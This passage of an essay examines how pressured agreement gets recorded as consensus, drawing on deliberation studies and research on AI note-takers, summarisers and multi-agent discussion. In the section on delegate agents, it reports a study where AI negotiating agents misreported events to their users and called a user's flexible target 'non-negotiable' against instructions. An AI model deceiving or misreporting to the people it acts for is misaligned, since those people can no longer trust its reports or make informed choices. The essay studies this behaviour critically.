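In October 2020, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by about 4 percentage points, while the participants preferred him by 28. Fishkin and colleagues found no sign that survey dropout explained the gap. They argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged, and that this affected how they voted. If so, the gap doesn't show that participants had privately kept their new policy opinions. But researchers who repeated only the policy questions would have found almost no lasting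 effect.

Dev's preference could also change back for a good reason, for example if the rival cancels its launch on Thursday. It helps to ask him on Friday whether he still believes the rival will launch in August. If he does but prefers September anyway, the rumour probably wasn't the reason for his earlier answer.

Someone who privately supports the group's choice days after a meeting may not have been persuaded during it, because people sometimes come to like a choice they first accepted as a concession. An organiser who asks privately right after Monday's meeting and again on Friday can at least see when the preference changed.

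| Monday | Friday | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June | June | He prefers June, and the preference has lasted |
| June | September | He changed his mind for a while, or his Monday answer was wrong |
| September | June | He accepted June first and came to prefer it later |
| September | September | His first choice never changed |

In the last row, Dev may have conceded, made a side deal or given in to pressure, so the organiser still needs answers to the other two questions.

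### Removing the pressure

The organiser can remove the consequences of refusing, instead of asking Dev to imagine that there are none. The department head might hand the decision to somebody else and leave the team to vote again.

*Do we advise as one likes?* tested something similar with people giving advice. Advisers tended to move their judgments towards the opinions of the person they were advising. Those who were then given a new person to advise were less likely to keep their changed judgments than those who stayed with the same person, so at least part of the shift depended on the relationship.

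If Dev returns to September when the head leaves, his agreement to June probably depended on her. He may have conceded out of fear, or he may have sincerely adopted June because he admired her, which Kelman called identification, and changed his mind when the admiration faded. The organiser can distinguish the two by asking Dev privately before the head leaves. He would say June if he admired her, and September if he feared her but trusted the promise of confidentiality.

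### Choices with real stakes

Another weakness of asking about an imaginary world is that the answer has no consequences. *Does choice change preferences?* lists this *hypothetical bias* among the problems with earlier experiments on choice.

The organiser could give the private vote a small real consequence. Suppose five colleagues vote, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that one randomly drawn ballot will replace the group's decision. Dev's ballot then has a 1 in 100 chance of setting the launch month. It matters only when it decides the month by itself, so he gains nothing by exaggerating or by voting for his second choice to block his third.

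The incentive to be honest is small, though. If Dev values September at 100 points and June at 60, a false vote for June loses him an average of 40/100, or 0.4 points. If the head's displeasure would be as bad for him as losing 30 points, he will vote falsely whenever he thinks the chance of her finding out about an honest vote is above 0.4/30, or about 1.3%. Real stakes discourage careless and tactical answers, but they do little to make a frightened person answer honestly.

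Private questions about related choices can also help. The organiser could ask Dev when to launch another product that faces the same rival. Someone who is only pretending that the rumour persuaded him has to work out on the spot what a persuaded person would say, and may get it wrong. But someone who prefers June for a different reason may also give a different answer, so a mismatch is a reason to ask more questions and doesn't prove that he is lying.

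### Measuring pressure without exposing anyone

A *list experiment* estimates how many people in a group hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. The organiser randomly splits the staff in half. One half receives four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true. The other half receives the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would have rejected June if I could have refused without consequences."

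If the first half reports an average of 2.1 true statements and the second half 2.5, about 40% of the staff would have rejected June. Nobody can tell who they are unless someone reports that all five statements are true. A second list could be used to ask about side deals in the same way.

We can't use the method to learn anything about Dev in particular, and it needs many people. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the estimated share is about 1.96 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each half. With 200 people in each half, the estimate is 40% give or take 20 points. With five in each half, the margin is more than 100 points, so a ten-person committee would learn nothing. A company could still combine the answers from many meetings to estimate how often its staff agree under pressure.

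### One reply or two

Researchers studying AI agents have to decide whether to ask for an agent's private answer together with its public one or separately. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* that this choice can determine whether an agent seems to have hidden its disagreement or changed its mind.

In the main task, five agents recommend one of two job candidates. They all read a briefing that lists three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each agent also has private notes, and all the agents' notes combined favour the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, the agents publish a recommendation and may each disclose one note.

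Suppose an agent privately favoured the stronger candidate in the previous round, sees most of the others recommend the weaker one, and now publicly recommends the weaker one too. When the agent gave its public and private answers in one reply, the private answer tended to stay with the stronger candidate, which looked like compliance. When the researchers asked for the private answer in a separate call, it tended to move to the majority's choice, which looked like a change of mind.

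Mansuri and colleagues use the separate call, arguing that a model that has just given a public answer tends to keep its private answer consistent with it. This doesn't explain the pattern well, because consistency should make the two answers match more often in a joint reply, and their printed instructions put the private answer first. Asking for a "private" and a "public" answer side by side may suggest to the model that the two should differ. The joint request also includes the agent's previous recommendation, which the separate call leaves out in this task. In Ni and Zou's experiments, some models gave in far more often when they couldn't see their earlier answer.

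The choice of method affects what Mansuri and colleagues' theory predicts. It uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent whose last private answer opposed the majority publicly sides with the majority.
- a is how often, in those rounds, its private answer has moved to the majority as well.
- γ is the rate at which agents that see disagreement correct a wrong answer, minus the rate at which they abandon a right one.

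They call c the withholding rate, although it includes agents that have really changed their answers. When nearly everyone is wrong, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

It grows only if (1 − c)·γ is greater than c·a, which means that c must be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Suppose c is 0.4 and γ is 0.25. If joint replies give an a of 0.25, the critical value is 0.5 and the theory predicts that the minority can win the others over. If separate calls give an a of 0.75, the critical value is 0.25 and the minority should die out. In practice, γ would change too. Yet Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion improved the groups' accuracy by similar amounts with either method, so the way of asking mostly changed the explanation rather than the outcome.

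With separate calls throughout, the groups gained less from discussion the further c rose above the critical value. This held for the hiring task and for two of three other sets of problems. In a further test, the researchers replaced agents' public answers with their private ones, which improved accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so by this measure they had little hidden disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answers as measurements and don't claim that they are what a model believes.

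Huang and colleagues had a related timing problem because they asked for private answers only between rounds. An agent could speak, hear several others and change its answer before the next private question. They therefore checked their results on the agents that spoke last in each round, because those agents heard nobody else before the question.

### Reasons to distrust a private answer

Dev may have something to gain by misleading the person who asks. If he hopes the survey will reopen the decision, he has a reason to say he felt pressured. If he expects a favour in return for giving way, he has a reason to say he still prefers September even if he now prefers June. The organiser can reduce the first temptation by announcing in advance that the answers won't change this decision, and the second by keeping Dev's answers from the colleagues who might owe him the favour.

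Dev may also doubt that his answer will stay confidential, and in a small team he would often be right. If five people vote secretly and June wins by four to one, everyone will guess that Dev cast the dissenting vote. A unanimous result reveals every vote. People may also distrust whoever counts the ballots. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a participant warned that anonymity can backfire if the results seem invented or controlled by people nobody can see. Participants wanted credible oversight and a way to question the outcome, but in a small group, publishing enough detail to check the count can expose the voters.

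A threshold for disclosure can protect a lone objector. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted privately, publicly, or under a rule that disclosed votes only when enough others agreed. Under the threshold rule, students took part and voiced controversial opinions at rates close to those under private voting, even though a third of the participants' votes became public. In Dev's team, an outside facilitator could promise to report objections to June only if at least three people object. June would then never hear about a single objector, and if she did hear objections, at least three people would face her displeasure together.

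Such a promise has to be credible, and some people will distrust any arrangement. The organiser can allow for this by assuming a higher rate of false yeses. If frightened people say yes to the second question as often as everyone else, the organiser learns nothing about pressure from a yes and should keep the estimate they had before asking. Using an error rate also addresses the complaint that a sceptic can explain away any private answer, because the sceptic has to state a rate and apply it to the answers they like as well.

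Asking again can itself put pressure on someone. If a facilitator asks Dev for the third time whether he really prefers September, Dev may conclude that September is the wrong answer. The wording matters too, even for a language model. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o difficult science questions a second time, it changed 8.8% of its answers if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider.

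With people, the organiser can use neutral wording and announce at the start that everyone will answer the same questions on Monday and Friday, so that nobody takes the second request as criticism. The organiser can also question a random half of the group only on Friday. If their answers match those of the people who answered twice, the Monday questions probably had little effect on the Friday answers.

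AI agents make this easier, because the researcher can leave each private question and answer out of the text the agent receives next. The researcher can then ask the agent the same question twenty times after the same conversation, without earlier answers affecting later ones. If 14 answers are September and 6 are June, a single private answer would have been a poor guide to how the agent ranks the two months.

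## How an AI can record pressured agreement as consensus

Whoever takes notes at Dev's meeting usually won't know why he said, "All right, June," and each of the four views leads to a different entry. A note-taker who thinks wants stay fixed would write that Dev conceded and still prefers September. One who thinks conversation changes what people want might write that he now prefers June. One who suspects hidden disagreement would write that he agreed aloud and that nobody knows what he prefers. One who judges agreements by what the partners do would leave out his preference and write that he will lend two testers by April.

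Most minutes contain none of these, only a sentence like "The team agreed on June". This is a *consensus record*, meaning minutes, a summary or a score stating that a group agreed. The project manager can safely act on that sentence, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence of what five people wanted. People made that mistake long before AI took notes.

### A town that agreed about walkways

*Disagreement and Consensus* (Karpowitz and Mansbridge, 2005) describes an attempt at planning by consensus in Princeton, New Jersey. In 2000, some prominent residents founded a group called Princeton Future to plan the area around a new library. The group held 34 small discussions in homes and churches, where moderators asked people what they liked about the town and what they would improve. Consultants turned the comments into a plan with a large square, new walkways, a food market, a few apartments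 and a parking garage. In July 2001, the borough council voted 4–2 to adopt it as a general guideline. A developer then proposed a smaller square, a bigger garage and more apartments, and Princeton Future backed the proposal after some small changes. One of the group's leaders announced, "There is community consensus," at a packed council meeting in August 2002.

Many residents told the council otherwise over the next few months. In a survey the following year, just over half of the registered voters who had heard of Princeton Future's recommendations disagreed with them. Even among people who had attended its meetings, 48% disagreed and 49% agreed. Some respondents may have been thinking of the developer's version by then, but these figures don't show a consensus.

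Princeton Future had a careful procedure for recording comments and videotaped the larger meetings, but its moderators never made residents face the hard choices. Everyone could like the walkways, but people from the surrounding township had to drive to the library and wanted more parking, some people who lived nearby didn't want the traffic, and the borough wanted to avoid raising taxes to pay for the garage. Even a perfect transcript of those discussions would have given a false picture, and so would an AI summary of it, because neither could include a conflict that nobody raised.

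Karpowitz and Mansbridge recommend *dynamic updating*, in which facilitators keep checking which interests the participants share and which conflict, and expect both to change as people talk. They warn against assuming either that discussion will reconcile everybody or that interests are fixed and only need to be discovered. They admit that the opponents might have been just as angry without the discussions.

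### A consensus with an objector

At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, its president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared a decision adopted although everybody had heard Bolivia object. Before the adoption, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), Bolivia restated its opposition in the closing plenary and complained that it had asked for a chance to discuss other countries' views. Espinosa replied that countries had been discussing the issues for years and that Bolivia's position would appear in the record.

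The two sides meant different things by "consensus". Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, reported that Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, took it to mean that nobody explicitly objected. Espinosa said it did not require unanimity or give anyone a right of veto. No rule could settle the matter, because the countries had never agreed on their rules of procedure and worked from a draft without voting rules, according to *A climate of consensus*, a paper from the Finnish foreign-policy institute FIIA. The paper argues that Cancún stretched the meaning of the word further than ever before in the UN climate talks.

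Espinosa had a strong practical case for letting nearly everyone outvote Bolivia. CBS News' *U.N. Conference Adopts Modest Climate Deal* described Bolivia's objection as the only one in a 193-nation conference that had adopted no climate action for three years. But this doesn't show that Bolivia agreed. Its objection was clear in the full record, but someone who saw only the word "consensus" might assume that every country had agreed.

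The conference had used more accurate wording a year earlier in Copenhagen. When some countries opposed the Copenhagen Accord, the conference only "took note" of it and let countries indicate their support individually. According to the Bulletin, more than 140 had done so by the time of Cancún. A list like that shows which countries support a text without implying anything about the rest.

### How a reluctant yes becomes a fact

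The same thing could happen to Dev in four steps. Suppose Tom and Ana want June from the start, while Mira, Dev and Lee want September. The news about the rival persuades Mira that June is better. Dev says, "All right, June." Lee, who objected early on that June leaves too little time for testing, says nothing more.

An AI note-taker first codes each person's position. If it codes assent as support, Dev becomes a supporter, and if it also treats silence as assent, so does Lee. Next it applies a threshold. If four out of five counts as consensus, this loose coding finds one, with five supporters, while stricter coding would find only three clear supporters and no consensus. The AI then summarizes two hours of talk in a paragraph that leaves out Lee's minute about testing. Months later, somebody planning next year's launches asks an AI assistant when the team likes to launch, and it answers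 "June" based on that paragraph.

The threshold for consensus can be surprisingly low. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built a chat system for groups of four. Their instructions to its summariser define a consensus as a position that at least two participants agree on, so in a group split two against two, both sides would have a consensus. This definition did little harm in their system, where the summary only gave another AI something to argue against, but it would be absurd in the minutes of a meeting.

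Copying the minutes into other documents makes the last step worse. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Dev prefers June, and that the minutes are three times as likely to report consensus if he does than if he doesn't. Reading them should raise the estimate to 43%. If the annual plan, the budget and the hiring forecast all repeat the minutes, and the reader counts each as new evidence, the estimate rises to about 95%, even though the copies add no information about Dev's preference.

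### The same discussions, with 24% or 57% consensus

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, shows how much the coding can matter. The study uses records of 100 online groups that discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. Participants answered alone, discussed the puzzle by text chat, and answered again. A group counted as reaching full consensus if all its final answers matched, whether or not they were right.

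| Whose final answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's, using the last recorded choice of anyone who went quiet | 100 | 24% |
| Members who submitted an answer | 98 | 52% |
| Members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57% |
| Every member's, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51% |

About a fifth of the participants never posted. Under the strictest rule, one silent person whose old answer differs from the group's is enough to break a consensus. Treating silence as agreement would give the same 57% as ignoring silent members, because in both cases only people who post can disagree. A reader who sees only one of these percentages can't tell how much of it comes from the discussions and how much from the rule.

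Shao then replayed the discussions with AI agents, all running one DeepSeek model, and gave each agent the first answer of a real participant. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full consensus. The AI versions did so 85% of the time in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. The agents almost never stayed silent.

The agents could agree on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agents could also agree without persuading one another. On the original puzzle, reasoning-mode agents that couldn't see each other's messages gave matching answers in 91% of groups. The conversation made a large difference in chat mode, where hiding the messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%.

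After seeing the results, Shao chose to limit the comparison to fully active groups, but another comparison, based on submitted answers, gave almost the same gap. The bias may reverse on questions without a right answer. In a small trial with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did. A company that simulates its staff to find out whether they would agree on June could therefore overestimate or underestimate their agreement.

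### What summarisers leave out

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Each writer said whether their opinion differed from most people's. Language models summarised the opinions. A smaller model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

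All the summarisers scored lower for people who thought they were in a minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about AI. For comparison, only about 0.07 separated the best and worst of the 18 models in overall quality. When the researchers instead picked out unusual opinions automatically, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen opinions, they were 0.002 or less.

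The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (about 0.48), and the random comparison can't rule out that the model underrates unusual opinions. Still, the examples suggest a plausible reason for the gap, which is that many self-described minority writers were hesitant. One was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as plenty of other people had also said. In Waters and Hans's study, the jurors who went along with a majority had also been less certain than the rest, so a summariser that favours confident statements may leave out the people most likely to have given way.

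A summary of 1,000 opinions has to give rare ones less space. But a single objection can make "everyone agreed" false, so a consensus record needs to keep it even if it took up very little of the meeting. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate, but they call preserving minority perspectives in its summaries "a non-trivial demand".

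### A facilitator that people liked

An AI that steers a discussion can affect what people agree on as well as how the minutes describe it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 879 people in groups of three help divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each round, every member divided a budget among three of the charities, talked with the group by text chat for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. In the larger of two studies, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons.

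The facilitators did not significantly change how closely the final answers matched, but they had little room to, since the median score after discussion was already the maximum. They did affect where the money went, which a manager who monitored only the agreement scores would have had no reason to check. Compared with unaided groups, those with the problem-spotting AI gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less, and those with the summarising AI gave it 3.8 points less. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals look like serious starting points by repeating them. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it should be repeated.

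Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't show more equal participation. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without an AI, 2.39 with the summarising AI and 2.14 with the other AI, and groups with either AI sent slightly fewer messages. People may reasonably feel included when somebody acknowledges their point. Their satisfaction isn't evidence that everyone had an equal say, and whoever writes the minutes shouldn't cite it as such.

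The experiment also rewarded agreement, because groups with higher consensus scores had more influence over the real donations. Suppose two members want to split their budget 50, 30 and 20 among three charities, and the third wants 40, 30 and 30. The researchers' formula gives them a score of 87 out of 100, which rises to 100 if the third member copies the other two. She may have moved ten points to give her group more influence, while liking the charities exactly as much as before. That would be an ordinary concession, but the score would rise just as much if she had changed her mind. A company that rewarded managers for "aligned" teams would have the same problem.

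### A delegate that overstates its case

People can also send an AI to negotiate for them, so the other participants hear their wishes second-hand. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models over things like the price of a bicycle. In some, the agent had a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, played by another AI, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

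Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 2.92% of negotiations without a user and 17.35% of those with one. In one case, the user described a target as strong but not a minimum, and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent still told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". If the agent had then accepted less, the log would have shown a major concession, even though the user had been flexible from the start.

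The agents also misled their own users. In about 13% of negotiations with a user, they reported something that didn't match what had happened or left out an important alternative. One urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. A user who agrees may think she is making a sensible concession. Her approval looks free and informed in the record, but she gave it after being misled about what she would get by holding out.

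The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real users might check more carefully than simulated ones. Agents with a user also had to learn the preferences by asking, while agents without one had them in writing, and some of the exaggeration may come from that difference. Even with these caveats, "my client insists" in a log is the agent's claim, and only the client can confirm it.

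### Speaking up through a machine

Lee and colleagues designed their system to help someone in Dev's position. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior a bolder one. The juniors also believed the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus. Every group did one task without AI. In the other task, half the groups had an AI that raised its own counterarguments every eight messages. The other groups' AI did this too and could also rephrase the junior's private messages and post them as its own. The seniors didn't know about the private messages.

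| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | Counterarguments | Relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments helped somewhat. Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, and one said it was a relief not to be the only person who stood out. But they didn't feel any safer speaking up, and overall about 80% of the groups' decisions still matched the seniors' preference. Relaying messages backfired. Juniors watched the group ignore their ideas, and some seniors said they paid less attention because the words came from an AI. Only about a dozen juniors used each version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

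The relay, though meant to protect the junior, would also create a problem for the minutes. Suppose the AI raises the junior's objection as its own, and the junior is then pressured into publicly accepting the safe option. An accurate list of who said what would show four people in agreement and attribute the only objection to the AI, with no record that the junior had dissented.

### Coming to believe the minutes

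Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that people often don't notice when someone gets their wishes wrong. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which one they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. Many explained why they had picked a face they had just rejected, sometimes by praising features that only that face had.

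False feedback about their own answers can also change people's political opinions. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of participants' answers to a political questionnaire, so that they appeared to have taken the opposite side. The participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again later, and once more a week after the first session, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers.

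AI minutes could do the same, though this is an inference that these experiments don't test. On Tuesday Dev reads that he "supported a June launch because of early sales". He vaguely remembers saying yes, and when his team asks him why, he repeats the reason and adds another. By the following week he may believe that he wanted June all along. His private preference would then have changed to match an entry that was false when it was written.

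The effect may well be weaker in real meetings. Dev argued for September for an hour in front of colleagues who remember it, and he cares more about the launch than about a stranger's face. He may also distrust an AI summary more than his own questionnaire. But people often read minutes days later, when they remember less, and a small error in emphasis is harder to spot than a reversed answer. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving some participants accurate minutes and others a version that changes "accepts" to "supports", then asking everyone privately a week later what they prefer.

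### What meeting assistants write down

AI notetakers usually produce a recap and a list of tasks. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) describes tools that deliver both within seconds of an hour-long video call. Microsoft has said that Copilot in Teams, its meeting software, can summarise who said what and where people agree or disagree, and suggest action items.

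A list of tasks can be a good record. An entry such as "Dev to lend two testers by 1 April" is specific and checkable, and it doesn't attribute a preference to Dev. Reporting open disagreement is useful too, though it won't help with Lee, who stopped disagreeing aloud. The risk lies mostly in the connecting sentences of the recap, where a fluent writer, human or machine, can slip from describing an outcome ("The team decided to launch in June") to attributing a preference to five people ("The team felt June was best") without noticing.

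### A better entry for Dev

When nobody knows why a position shifted, the note-taker can record the shift and leave the cause open. For Dev's meeting that might look like this:

| | At the start | At the end | Reason given | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | June | June | Early sales | Says he prefers June |
| Ana | June | June | Early sales | Says she prefers June |
| Mira | September | June | Rival's August launch | Accepts June, citing the rival |
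| Dev | September | June | None | Accepts June; preference not stated |
| Lee | September | Silent | None | Objected about testing time; no final position |

One line would go above the table: "The team will launch in June. There was no vote." People who hold any of the four views could accept this record as a description of the meeting and keep arguing about Dev. The record also helps with later decisions, because the project manager knows to ask Mira again if the rival cancels its launch, and knows who predicted the delay if testing falls behind.

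The easiest step is to distinguish "accepts" from "prefers" in the notes. An AI note-taker can write "prefers" only when the speaker has compared the options aloud, and "accepts" otherwise. This changes one word, needs no extra questions and reveals nothing that the others in the room didn't hear. Even when the speaker has compared the options, "says she prefers" is safer, because a frightened person can also claim a preference.

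Asking people privately before publishing the minutes would add more, but the order matters. If Dev sees a draft that says he supported June, he may adopt that view, as the choice-blindness participants did. The organiser should first ask for his ranking, using the kind of private questions that can separate a concession from pressure, and then show him the draft. A right to correct the minutes is worthwhile too, but it won't catch every error. If 10 entries in 100 are wrong and people spot half of them, five errors remain, and the people they misdescribe now appear to have approved them. An organiser who treats an unanswered email as confirmation is also counting silence as agreement again.

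### What a fuller record costs

A named record of objections can create the pressure it is meant to reveal. Dev values his alternative at 70 and June at 60, so he can hold out as long as the consequences of refusing subtract less than 10. If the department head's irritation subtracts 6, he refuses, because 64 is more than 60. But if the minutes also include a searchable entry under his name that she can bring up at his next review, and this subtracts another 5, refusing is worth only 59. He then gives in, and the improved minutes accurately report that he accepted June.

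There is evidence that people are less candid when their words are recorded. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members of the US interest-rate committee voiced less dissent in its meetings after the Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to publish the transcripts. The corporate lawyer Justin Daniels told the Associated Press that he won't discuss anything of substance until the AI notetaker is off. If others do the same, the AI will record only the part of the meeting in which people are less candid.

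The tools also create a confidentiality risk, because they record everything people say and the records may reach people who shouldn't see them. According to the same article, a federal judge in New York ordered a defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. A file of employees' private rankings, with notes on who felt pressured, would be far more sensitive than ordinary minutes. The organiser could delete the private answers once the minutes are final, or publish only a count, such as "two people accepted June without preferring it". In a team of five, though, colleagues could probably guess who those two people were.

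Groups also need to finish things. If Dev can correct the minutes, he may try to use the correction to reopen the launch date, and a lone holdout could delay every decision this way. The organiser can prevent this by letting people correct only what the minutes attribute to them. Dev could change "supports" to "accepts" within three days, but the launch would stay in June. To reopen the decision, he would need to present a new fact or show that somebody had threatened him.

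Because of these costs, it makes sense to match the record to its use. A team choosing where to have lunch doesn't need to fill in a table. For most working decisions, the outcome, the tasks and the word "accepts" are enough, with an objection noted by name only when the objector asks for it, as in a formal dissent. Confirming preferences privately is worth the trouble when other people will treat the record as evidence of what the participants want, for example when a council cites public support for a plan or a company trains an AI assistant on its staff's past decisions. If the organiser can't protect the people who answer, it is better to leave their preferences out and note that nobody asked about them.
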